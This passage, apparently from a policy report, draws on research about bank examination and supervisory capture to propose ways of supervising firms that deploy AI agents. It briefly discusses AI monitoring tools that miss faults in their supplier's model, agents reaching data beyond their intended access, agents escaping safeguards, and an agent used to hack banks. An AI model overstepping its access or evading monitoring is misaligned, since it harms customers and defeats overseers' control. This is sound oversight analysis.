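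Before Segarra was fired, she and Silva disagreed about her finding that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. After she reached that conclusion, Silva learned that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on the subject, and pressed her to say that the bank had a policy but needed to improve it. She refused, but offered to submit her conclusion and let her superiors overrule it. Silva fired her a week later.

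The New York Fed says it fired Segarra for poor performance, not for her views on any bank. Some colleagues had found her abrasive, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. Two former examiners told ProPublica that Goldman's code fell short of the guidance. The recordings are unusually direct evidence of how one team behaved, but Segarra chose when to record and journalists chose what to broadcast.

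Dudley answered the critics at a Senate hearing in November 2014. Senator Elizabeth Warren told him there to fix the agency or make way for someone who would, according to the New York Times' *New York Fed Is Criticized on Oversight* (2014). In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) listed changes since the crisis. A committee of 16, only three of them from New York, now made the most important decisions about the 15 largest firms. Managers judged examiners partly on their willingness to share their own views. Dudley gave no evidence that these changes had made examiners tougher, but he cited 36 public enforcement actions since 2009, with $1.2 billion in fines, which would be surprising from a thoroughly captured agency.

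### Two supervisors at the same bank

Stories like Segarra's can't show whether a different supervisor would have been tougher with the same bank. Comparing banks supervised by different agencies would not answer that question either, because banks partly choose their supervisor and may pick a lenient one.

A 1994 law made a fairer comparison possible by letting state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. A bank could not choose whose turn it was. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the CAMELS ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

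Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset this by raising ratings more often. The gap between federal and state supervisors was widest for the management score, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors.

The leniency seems to have done harm, since states with relatively lenient supervisors had more bank failures. A weak local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures, but the researchers also found that a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble if its own state supervisor had been unusually lenient.

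Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the revolving door as the reason for state supervisors' leniency. State supervisors were more lenient where unemployment was high and where their agencies were short of money and trained staff. An official who spares a weak bank in a local recession may be trying to protect jobs, although bankers have an interest in encouraging the belief that leniency does so. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper attributed some of the leniency to capture by "industry constituents", while the 2013 version refers instead to concern for the local economy.

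Most of these banks were small. At the start of the study, the banks whose supervision the FDIC shared with the states had average assets of $95 million. The results are therefore weak evidence about supervision at a firm like Goldman, where a standing team stays for years.

### The revolving door

Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC during the financial crisis, wanted to ban officials for life from working for financial firms they had regulated, PBS reports. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tested the fear behind such proposals in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They collected the career histories of 34,064 current and former employees of American banking agencies from a professional networking website.

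The researchers found that more examiners left for banks in states and years where the most severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, were more frequent. If examiners earned jobs at banks by being lenient, fewer should have left when enforcement was strict. The finding fits another explanation, which the researchers call regulatory schooling. Officials learn complicated rules, then sell that knowledge to banks that need help complying. A selfish official would then prefer complicated rules to lax ones.

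Lucca and colleagues call this evidence "admittedly naïve". State-level totals cannot show whether an individual examiner favoured a particular bank. Banks also need more compliance staff during a crackdown, so more examiners could leave for banks even if some had traded leniency for a job.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. Lucca and colleagues mention research from 1986 on members of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones. Those who later joined the industry had voted more in its favour during their final year in office. Shive and Forster, however, found in 2017 that financial firms tended to become less risky after hiring a former regulator. Former regulators may bring useful knowledge, but firms that have already decided to be more careful may also be more likely to hire them.

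Keeping good people may be a bigger problem for the agencies than corruption. About 88 per cent of those who joined in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined in 2008. Better-educated employees tended to leave sooner. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, the researchers warn that restrictions on leaving could make it harder to attract the best people.

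### What the remedies cost

In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the OCC could do more to reduce the risk of capture at large banks. The GAO assessed the agency's safeguards, which is easier than showing that anyone has been captured. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills collects a range of safeguards that supervisors of AI companies could borrow, though few have been rigorously tested.

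Rotation, which the Federal Reserve already requires after five years at most, loses some of the expertise examiners have built up. If an examiner needs a year to learn a complicated firm, learning takes up a fifth of a five-year posting and a third of a three-year one. Rotation would also come far too late if capture sets in within three weeks, as one supervisor told Beim. Moving examiners from the bank's offices to their own headquarters, another item on Wills's list, works from the first day, but they miss some of the casual conversations in which they might learn that something is wrong.

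A **cooling-off period** makes examiners wait before they can join a firm they supervised. American law requires the senior examiners of a bank to wait one year, and Wills suggests several years. A long wait makes a secret promise of a job less valuable, since the bank would have to honour it years later. But it does nothing about cultural capture, and it deters honest recruits as well as dishonest ones.

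Horizontal examinations make it easier to notice when one team is more lenient than the rest. If eight teams examine the same question at eight banks and seven find serious faults, managers can ask the eighth why it found none. But if every team has absorbed the industry's outlook, none will stand out.

Wills also suggests dividing responsibility among agencies, so that a bank would have to capture more than one. The 1994 law provides some evidence on this, because it had state and federal supervisors take turns examining a bank, where previously both had examined it in each period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient after the change, because the tougher agency was absent half the time. A second agency therefore helps most if it does its own examination every time, which roughly doubles the work. Peer review, in which outsiders check a sample of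 another team's conclusions, applies the same idea but takes less work.

The remaining proposals are to hire people with different outlooks and to appoint a devil's advocate. Segarra's case suggests that hiring a dissenter achieves little if managers can remove the dissent before anyone else reads it. Her own suggestion, which would have cost almost nothing, was to let examiners file their conclusions under their own names and to require a manager who overruled an examiner to write down the reason. Peer reviewers could then read both versions.

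### Who would examine AI agents

The job market would be a bigger problem for the supervision of AI agents than it is for bank supervision. Wills warns that capture is a particular risk where firms can pay much higher salaries, and suggests that agencies compete for staff by offering public service and real authority.

Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year at an AI developer, and a supervisor offers $180,000. Three years of public service would cost the engineer $660,000. A two-year cooling-off period in a job that pays $250,000 would add $300,000, for a total of $960,000. Some people would give up $660,000 but not $960,000. The agency could cover the extra $300,000. For 20 engineers that would come to $6 million, which is modest compared with the harm of having nobody who understands the logs.

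A cooling-off period is also harder on supervisors when there are few employers. A bank examiner who cannot join one bank can apply to thousands of others, but an AI specialist barred from all the leading developers may lose most of the jobs that made the specialism worth learning. Departures also matter more in small agencies. If four people left the EU AI Office's safety unit for developers, the unit would lose a tenth of its staff.

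Deployers are different because they include retailers, hospitals and insurers, none of which dominates the hiring of examiners. An examiner of these firms would often be most tempted by a job with the developer that supplies their agents. Suppose an examiner is investigating why a hospital group's agents postponed urgent appointments, and the logs do not show whether the cause was the hospital's vague instructions or a fault in the AI model. An examiner who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to blame the instructions, and the hospital group may not know enough to object. Rules that only barred examiners from joining the firms they examine would not stop them from joining the developer.

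Cultural capture could also be strong, because leading developers have prestige and many examiners would have studied with their employees. Von Knebel warns in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators who fall behind the technology can no longer ask critical questions. Even well-meaning officials would then have to rely on the developer's explanations. Capture could begin before any examiner starts work. Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that companies already have extensive influence over American discussions of how to regulate general-purpose AI.

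Some proposals would give much of the supervision to private auditors. When a firm can choose and pay its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the firm. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the American advocacy group ARI, would therefore have the government assign some of the audits.

### Secrecy and borrowed tools

The public learned how the New York Fed handled the Santander deal only because an examiner had secretly recorded the meetings. Supervisors of most companies that deploy AI agents would have less reason to keep their findings secret, because publishing one would not start a bank run. Attackers could exploit a security flaw if it were published before the company fixed it, but a supervisor could publish most findings once the problems are fixed. It could also publish how many findings are overdue and how often its own managers softened an examiner's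 draft.

The best software for screening agents' logs may come from companies that the agency supervises, or whose customers it supervises. This would make the agency more dependent on the industry it supervises than bank examiners ever were. An agency that reads its logs with a developer's AI model would lose that tool if it ordered the model off the market. The developer might also learn from the agency's requests what the examiners were looking for.

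The tool might also overlook faults in runs by the same AI model it uses. Examiners could check by planting the same 100 faults in logs from the supplier's model and in logs from a rival's. If the tool caught 90 of the faults in the rival's logs but only 70 in the supplier's, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. The agency could then use a second developer's tool for logs from the supplier's model. Running an open-weight model on the agency's own computers would prevent the supplier from withdrawing the tool or eavesdropping.

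### Two teams, one set of logs

Agarwal and colleagues explain that the ideal test of leniency would have two supervisors examine the same bank at the same time. The supervisors they studied took turns, so the bank could change between visits. With AI agents, two supervisors could examine the same logs at the same time, because logs are easy to copy.

Suppose the regular team at a parcel-delivery company reads 500 runs and records 12 faults. A team from another office reads the same runs without knowing the first team's result, and records 30. One person reading 200 runs a day can finish this second reading in two and a half days. A third group then decides the cases where the teams disagreed, without knowing which team said what. If it mostly sides with the outside team, the regular team has been too lenient.

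The test would not show whether the regular team was hoping for jobs, had grown fond of the company's engineers or was tired. The reason matters less to the agency than to an academic researcher, because the agency could correct the ratings and change the team without proving anyone's motive. Both teams could still miss the same problems, especially if they trained at the same developer.

### The overzealous examiner

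Wills also warns that supervisors may use their powers too vigorously and block useful innovations. People may blame an examiner who lets an agent keep a permission if the agent causes harm, but few will blame the examiner for a useful service that never appeared. If the regulatory schooling theory is right, examiners may even gain from demanding elaborate procedures that firms will later pay them to explain.

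A nervous examiner might insist that an employee approve all 200,000 of the online retailer's yearly refunds. At three minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours a year and cost $250,000 at $25 an hour. It would prevent at most 100 wrong refunds of up to $200 each, or $20,000 in total, and customers would wait longer for their money. It would be more sensible to require approval only for the largest refunds, or to correct the way the agents match names.

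A firm should be able to appeal to someone outside the examining team, and examiners should have to estimate what their demands will cost. Firms will challenge decisions that are too strict but never those that are too lenient, so the officials who hear appeals should also reopen a random sample of cases in which examiners found nothing wrong.

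## The measured effects of examination, and the bank failures of 2023

Supervisors spend most of their time on banks that are large or in trouble. Comparing heavily examined banks with other banks would therefore make examination look harmful. To find out whether examination helps, economists have looked for banks that received more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their financial health.

### More attention by accident of geography

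*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) used the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's 12 supervisory districts, which date from 1913. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion would be one of the most important in St Louis but a minor one in New York.

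Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that roughly the top five banks in each district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Researchers matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The closely watched banks had 15 to 25 per cent fewer bad loans and steadier profits than their matches, especially in downturns, but grew about as fast and earned about as much. The researchers estimated that 20 per cent more hours made a bank safer by about as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points to its capital ratio.

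The study excluded the largest banks because no lower-ranked bank resembled them. The top banks in a district may also have advantages that the matching did not account for, such as loyal local customers.

### Two supervisors for 500 lenders

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reconstructs a more dramatic experiment, created by a botched office move. An agency in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, in five states. In 1983 it moved to Dallas, where Texans had wanted it since the 1950s. The agency offered its staff fairly meagre relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they had to cover almost 500 lenders across 550,000 square miles. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

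Congress had recently allowed these lenders to make riskier property loans. By the end of 1985, lenders in the affected district had raised the share of their assets in such investments by about 7 percentage points more than lenders elsewhere. They also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they relied more on items such as goodwill; without those items, the ratios fell by about one percentage point. In early 1986 other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort, and the build-up of risk stopped.

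The Texas oil boom and bust seems unlikely to explain the extra risk-taking. Lenders in Arkansas took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, though neither state produced much oil. Commercial banks in the affected district, which had different supervisors, showed no similar change. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the lapse caused 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

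This is strong evidence that having almost no supervisors is dangerous, particularly just after deregulation, but weaker evidence about what would happen if an agency with 1,000 examiners lost 100 of them.

### Why strict examiners have more failures

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the rotation between lenient state examiners and stricter federal ones to compare banks that happened to be due a federal examination early in the 2007 to 2009 crisis with banks that were due a state one. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, when the average chance was only 3.4 per cent.

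Strict examiners made banks admit their losses, and closed some that lenient examiners would have left open. Because officials decide when to close a bank, these extra closures are not by themselves an argument for leniency. Strict examiners also closed failing banks about a year sooner. The FDIC's losses on those banks were lower by about 9 per cent of the banks' assets, compared with an average loss of about 23 per cent.

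Strict supervision also reduced lending. According to conference slides by Correia and colleagues, it lowered loan growth by 5.8 percentage points between mid-2008 and the end of 2013. Some of the lost loans would only have delayed the failure of unviable borrowers, but lending to businesses with lower default rates fell too.

Correia and colleagues also summarise studies from other settings. Bonfim and others found that after on-site inspections, Portuguese banks had less incentive to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because their lenders keep lending. Granja and Leuz found that the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had been patient with Washington Mutual, led banks to correct weak management and lending practices, after which they lent more. Strict supervision may therefore reduce credit in a crisis but increase it once banks have fixed their problems.

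### What the averages leave out

These studies make it fairly likely that examination reduces ordinary risk. Most of the researchers behind the American studies worked for the Federal Reserve, which gave them access to confidential records but had an interest in the results. They measured some costs, such as lower profits and less lending, but did not compare the benefits with the full cost of supervision, which includes employing more than 5,000 examiners at the OCC and the Federal Reserve alone.

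Rare disasters are a bigger gap in the evidence. Large banks fail so seldom that Hirtle and colleagues had to study bad loans and volatile profits instead. Those measures would have missed the main danger at Silicon Valley Bank, because its bonds were almost certain to be repaid.

Correia and colleagues also tested how well examiners' ratings predict failure. The table shows how often a forecast correctly ranked a bank that later failed as riskier than one that did not. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

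| Forecast based on | Failure within a year | Failure four to five years later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Examiners' CAMELS ratings | 96% | 66% |
| Published financial statements | 94% | 78% |

Examiners are very good at recognising a bank that is about to fail. Years before a failure, though, rapid loan growth is a better warning than a poor rating. The ratings of the 1980s had the same weakness.

### Silicon Valley Bank

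Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology start-ups, quadrupled in size in a few years. Ninety-four per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry. The bank put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. Its securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates reduced their value by about 6.2 per cent.

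Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. At the end of the year the bank reported $15 billion of capital, but at market prices its capital would have been minus $3 billion. The rules let all but the largest banks leave losses on bonds out of their capital until they sold them, so the bank's capital ratio still looked healthy.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to a Federal Reserve review led by Michael Barr and published in April 2023. Supervisors had also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to improve its risk management, but had not finished it.

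But the examiners missed how serious the main danger was. Tarullo concludes from the published files that they concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing its cash and paid too little attention to how much cash it could raise. They seem to have found the government-backed bonds reassuring. When the bank's own risk models gave bad results, its managers changed the models' assumptions instead of the business, and the examiners did not respond quickly or firmly. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of its final year. A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that "everything" had gone wrong.

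On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, over twice what Washington Mutual's depositors had withdrawn in eight days. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that day. To make the bank safer, supervisors would have had to act in 2021 or 2022, when it could still have sold bonds or raised capital without causing alarm.

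Signature Bank, which had similar weaknesses, failed the same weekend, and First Republic followed in May. All three had been among the 30 largest American banks.

### Credit Suisse

Supervisors of Credit Suisse found more problems but failed to change the bank, and its scandals continued. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews there from 2018 to 2022 and recorded 382 points that required action. It classed the risk as high or critical in 113 of those points.

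Credit Suisse lost customers more slowly than Silicon Valley Bank did. Its deposits fell by about 138 billion francs in the last three months of 2022, well before the final run and the sale to UBS in March 2023. FINMA therefore had months of warning, in addition to years of findings.

FINMA blamed its limited legal powers and asked for the right to fine banks. Its argument is reasonable, because a bank that isn't fined for ignoring one finding has little reason to act quickly on the next. But FINMA was judging its own work, and it could already bar individual managers from the industry.

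### Why Tarullo expects more failures

Tarullo argued in July 2026 that failures like Silicon Valley Bank's will recur even under officials who want strict supervision. He accepts that supervision does some good on average, but doubts whether it works well enough to catch a serious weakness at a bank that is obeying the rules.

He points to politics as well as the lack of an agreed standard for how safe a bank should be. In good times, few people want examiners to be stricter. In 2006 the agencies proposed guidance on lending against commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt the economy. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

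Bosses and the public also find it hard to judge supervisors' work. A bank that thinks an examiner is too strict will complain, but nobody outside can see a danger the examiner has overlooked.

Tarullo's most original point is about how the agencies manage their own staff. Senior officials send examiners a list of priorities, often for good reasons. Examiners who follow the list are safe from criticism, but if they spend a month on an unlisted worry, their superiors may dismiss it and reprimand them. Supervisors have told Tarullo over the years that a future bank failure seems unlikely, but ignoring the leadership's priorities harms their careers immediately. As the list grows, examiners have less time for anything unexpected and may pester banks about trivial matters on it.

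His evidence for this is mostly conversations and case studies, and he concedes that case studies of failed banks make every past decision look worse. Still, his account explains how examiners at Silicon Valley Bank could produce so many findings yet miss the most important risk.

### Could AI do better?

Tarullo considers several remedies and finds problems with most of them. Governments could abolish supervision and require much more capital, but banks would probably lend less, or lending would move to less regulated firms. Agencies could pay examiners according to the market price of a bank's shares and bonds, but those prices cannot reflect problems that investors don't know about. The elaborate committees that the Federal Reserve uses for the eight most important American banks might help elsewhere, but there are not enough skilled people to staff them for thousands of banks.

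Tarullo thinks AI may be the best hope. An AI model would read banks' financial reports, confidential examination files and market data, and look for anomalies. Examiners would have to investigate each warning and record their decision, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. The model's warnings would not depend on examiners' willingness to risk a promotion by raising concerns that a manager might reject. Tarullo admits that the proposal has a "deus ex machina feel" and would need a long trial alongside ordinary examinations.

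The written record seems more important than the AI model. Federal Reserve staff in Washington already had a statistical model that indicated a possible cash problem at Silicon Valley Bank, but nobody followed it up. A more capable system would not have helped if its warnings had gone to the same people under the same rules. If it produced hundreds of warnings, it could even make matters worse by giving examiners another long list to work through.

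Few supervisors are close to trying this. In a December 2025 survey of 148 financial supervisors, reported by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues for S&P Global, only 2 per cent had generative AI in sustained use, another 16 per cent had deployed it in a limited way, and 16 per cent were running pilots. More than half said they were unable to assess the AI tools that banks use. In a separate survey, 30 per cent of financial firms claimed to have fully deployed generative AI.

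Some early projects save a lot of time. One central bank uses an agent to help analyse the risks of the firms it supervises, and a review that used to take a week now takes less than a day. Italy's securities regulator can check a green bond's disclosures for misleading claims in ten minutes, down from four hours. These figures don't show whether the reviews are more accurate. One contributor to the article that reports them is a company that sells technology to governments, so it has an interest in wider adoption.

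### The American cuts

American supervision shrank after the failures of 2023. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would reduce its supervision staff by 30 per cent, and the OCC also cut jobs. The same month the OCC and the FDIC proposed to narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, mainly to conduct likely to cause material financial harm. The Federal Reserve then changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as well managed even if its governance and controls are deficient. Since April 2026 its examiners have needed specific approval for any horizontal examination.

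Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, says examiners should focus less on processes and documents and more on material financial risks. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports her view, since examiners there spent too much time on procedures and too little on the bonds. Tarullo agrees that examiners sometimes insist on a supposed best practice when a bank's own method works just as well. Correia and colleagues' finding that strictness reduces credit also supports restraint.

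But this argument supports giving examiners different work, and does not by itself justify having fewer of them. Bad procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, as when Silicon Valley Bank's managers rewrote their assumptions. Restricting horizontal examinations also makes it harder to notice that many banks hold the same falling bonds. The savings and loan study suggests that losing experienced supervisors can be expensive, although a 30 per cent cut is much smaller than losing nearly all of them.

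Politicians may also gain more influence over supervisors. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though perhaps not to the Federal Reserve. He worries that officials who can lose their jobs at any time will favour immediate lending over long-term safety.

### Findings with a deadline

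The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse strengthen the case for supervisory findings with deadlines and automatic consequences, like the one suggested earlier for the hospital group's agents. To be effective, such a finding needs a well-designed test and strict limits on extensions.

Suppose a car-hire company uses AI agents to compare photographs taken before and after each rental and charge customers for new damage. Examiners find that the agents sometimes charge for scratches that were already there. The examiners give the company 60 days to have the agents pass a test. If the agents haven't passed by then, employees must approve each damage charge.

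For the test, examiners submit photographs of 200 cars with old scratches, and the agents pass if they charge for no more than one. Agents that still wrongly charge 2 per cent of the time would have about a 9 per cent chance of passing, while those that do so 0.1 per cent of the time would have about a 98 per cent chance. The examiners should choose the photographs and define an old scratch themselves. Otherwise the company could change its assumptions, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

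An official outside the examining team could grant the supervisor one extension of 30 days, but would have to sign it and publish the reason. The supervisor would therefore need approval to delay, whereas examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had to work through slow internal procedures before they could act.

Examiners may hesitate to write a finding if they know it will disrupt a business. The supervisor should therefore reserve automatic consequences for faults that can hurt outsiders, and not apply them to faults like a missing signature on a policy document.

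Deadlines also don't help with dangers that no examiner has noticed. To keep the list of priorities from taking up all of the examiners' time, the supervisor could let each team spend a fifth of its hours on anything that looks odd, and promise not to penalise a team whose suspicions turn out to be wrong.

### A trial of examination

Economists studying bank supervision have had to rely on natural experiments created by office moves or accidents of geography, but a new supervisor of AI agents could run a randomized experiment. It would not have enough staff to examine every deployer in its first year, so it could start with any firms too dangerous to leave waiting and choose the order of the rest by lottery.

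Suppose a supervisor selects 600 firms and divides them at random into three groups of 200. One group waits a year for its first examination. The other two are examined during that year, one receiving ordinary findings and the other receiving findings with deadlines and automatic consequences. If each examination takes three people two weeks, the 400 examinations would occupy about 50 people for most of a year.

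To measure the results, a separate team that does not know which group each firm is in could send every firm 500 disguised customer requests at the end of the year and count how many the agents mishandle. The supervisor should not judge the results by counting reported incidents, because examined firms will probably find and report more of their faults. Examination could then appear to cause harm, much as strict bank examiners appeared to cause failures.

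Suppose agents at unexamined firms mishandle 4 per cent of the requests on average, and the measured rate typically varies by about 3.1 percentage points from firm to firm. The standard error of the difference between two groups (roughly, its typical random error) would be

√(2 × 3.1² ÷ 200) ≈ 0.31 percentage points

If examination reduced the average from 4 to 3 per cent, the trial would have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the reduction. The supervisor should also record the burdens of examination, including the staff time it takes and the valid requests that more cautious agents refuse.

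If firms share an AI model, an examination at one firm may lead the developer to correct a fault in the model for all of them. Firms in the waiting group will then benefit too, and the trial will underestimate the effect of examination. The supervisor could check for this by comparing the effect on faults in the AI model with the effect on faults in firms' own instructions and permissions.

Even this trial would provide little evidence about disasters. If one firm in 200 has a very serious incident each year, and examination halves that risk, the supervisor would need about 9,400 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. The supervisor could partly make up for this by comparing how quickly the groups respond in unannounced drills like the electricity supplier's.

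## Supervision reaches AI agents and AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Banks use AI agents, so some firms that deploy agents already have supervisors with the power to ask about them. American bank examiners began asking about agents in 2026. Around the same time, state legislators passed laws on the companies that develop the most advanced AI, and academics and executives proposed supervising those companies with methods borrowed from finance.

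### Guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage statistical models, such as those that estimate loan losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, says a bank should keep a list of its models and normally test each one before using it. The bank should also compare the models' estimates with what later happens, have independent experts challenge the models, and look for weaknesses that several models share, such as a common source of data. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion of assets.

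The guidance gives banks about 12 pages of advice on models such as a formula that predicts whether a borrower will default. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or AI agents, which might write to the borrower and change the repayment date. In a footnote, the agencies call both technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to work out its own controls.

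There is a reasonable case for leaving agents out of the guidance, which concerns methods that turn data into numerical estimates. If a bank predicts that 2 per cent of its borrowers will default, it can later count how many did. An agent that answers a customer's email produces no estimate to check, and its supplier may update the AI model before the bank has finished testing the last version. Applying the old procedures to agents might have created a lot of paperwork without making them much safer. But examiners now have no shared standard for judging a bank's agents.

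The guidance is also unenforceable, even for the methods it covers. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against breaches of the law and "unsafe or unsound" practices. If the OCC and the FDIC limit that phrase mainly to material financial harm, as they have proposed, it will not cover many of the mistakes agents make. Suppose an agent at a bank with $50 billion of assets tells 3,000 customers the wrong repayment date, and each pays a $40 late fee. The customers lose $120,000 in total, which is trivial for the bank. An examiner might be able to use consumer protection law, but ordinary prudential supervision is meant to protect the bank.

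More guidance may follow. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, states that the three agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. At a May meeting of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of American regulators, one official repeated that the guidance was not meant for agents. FSOC's *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) reports that he also said supervision needed to develop alongside AI.

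### What examiners ask anyway

Examiners can ask banks about AI without new guidance. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters story citing three anonymous sources, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have started asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. One source said AI now comes up in every bank examination.

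Examiners ask what data each AI tool can reach, who oversees it, whether the bank has a "kill switch" and who has the authority to use it. They also ask whether the bank's AI suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards. One source said examiners want to know how a bank would leave a supplier after a security breach.

Their main concern is that an AI tool might do or see more than the bank intended. Suppose a bank's agents clear false alarms in sanctions screening, and the bank's map correctly shows that they read customers' names and payments. If those records are on a shared drive that also holds employees' medical files, the agents may be able to open those files too. The map would not show this, so the examiners would also need a list of everything the agents' accounts can open.

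Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI, whether they used agents to defend against cyberattacks, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack or breakdown. The security company CrowdStrike had recently said that a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed agent, together with Anthropic's Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks.

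A kill switch helps against a bank's own faulty agent but not against an attacker's. Recovery plans help with both, which may be why European supervisors have put so much effort into them. The American questions about control will become more important as banks give agents longer tasks. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that JPMorgan planned to introduce agents later in the year that could work for hours without human intervention.

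State officials supervise most American banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published a guide to examining banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The guide gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and tiers for sorting uses of AI by risk. With tiers like these, an examiner could spend ten minutes on a chatbot that gives customers opening hours and two days on agents that approve loans.

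State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, but those banks hold only a third of the industry's assets. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 of them with $8.38 trillion in assets, an average of about $2.4 billion each, so most are far below the $30 billion level in the federal guidance. A bank of that size will probably rent its AI from a supplier, so state examiners will often ask a small bank about a product that the supplier understands much better.

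In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body, asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), they cover areas including board oversight, model selection, data quality and human oversight. The FSB (2026) planned to issue a final version for the G20 later in the year. The practices are not meant to be an international standard, but Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* predicts that supervisors may come to use them as a benchmark. That could give examiners some of the shared standard that the American agencies chose not to write.

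### A partial trial

These bank examinations are the closest thing so far to a real-world test of supervising firms that run agents. The questions are much like those examiners might ask the online retailer discussed earlier.

The trial has not yet shown that such questions make agents safer. In June the examiners were only gathering information, and neither Reuters report mentions a case in which they made a bank change an agent. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, because examinations are confidential. Examiners may also struggle to judge the answers, a problem many supervisors admitted to in the S&P Global survey.

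In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that some banks were strengthening controls on their own agents. This might be what successful supervision looks like, but the banks were worried about agents escaping safeguards and might have strengthened the controls even without examiners.

Other industries may also get worse results than banks. A large bank has compliance staff who deal with examiners all year and has long experience documenting its systems. A hotel chain might not know who should answer the same list of questions.

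The agencies could make the trial more informative by publishing aggregate figures that don't identify any bank, such as how many banks had maps that left out some of their agents, or how long banks took to switch an agent off when an examiner asked for a demonstration.

People disagree about whether examiners need more powers. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. Bowman, of the Federal Reserve, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch*), but a group of state attorneys general want Congress to bring agents under closer oversight (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to drop recent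 policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Harker's point and the senator's are compatible. Examiners can demand almost any record about an agent, but this power is of limited use if they cannot easily turn what they learn into a supervisory finding.

Bank examiners also have little access to the developers of the AI models that banks use. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed financial officials in April 2026, most European regulators had been unable to test it, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). An examiner can ask a bank how it would switch Mythos off, but the bank may not know what Anthropic has discovered about the model's behaviour.

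### State laws on developers

Three states have passed laws that apply to the developers of the most advanced AI. Koonin (2026) puts the number of proposed AI measures in state legislatures in 2026 at about 370.

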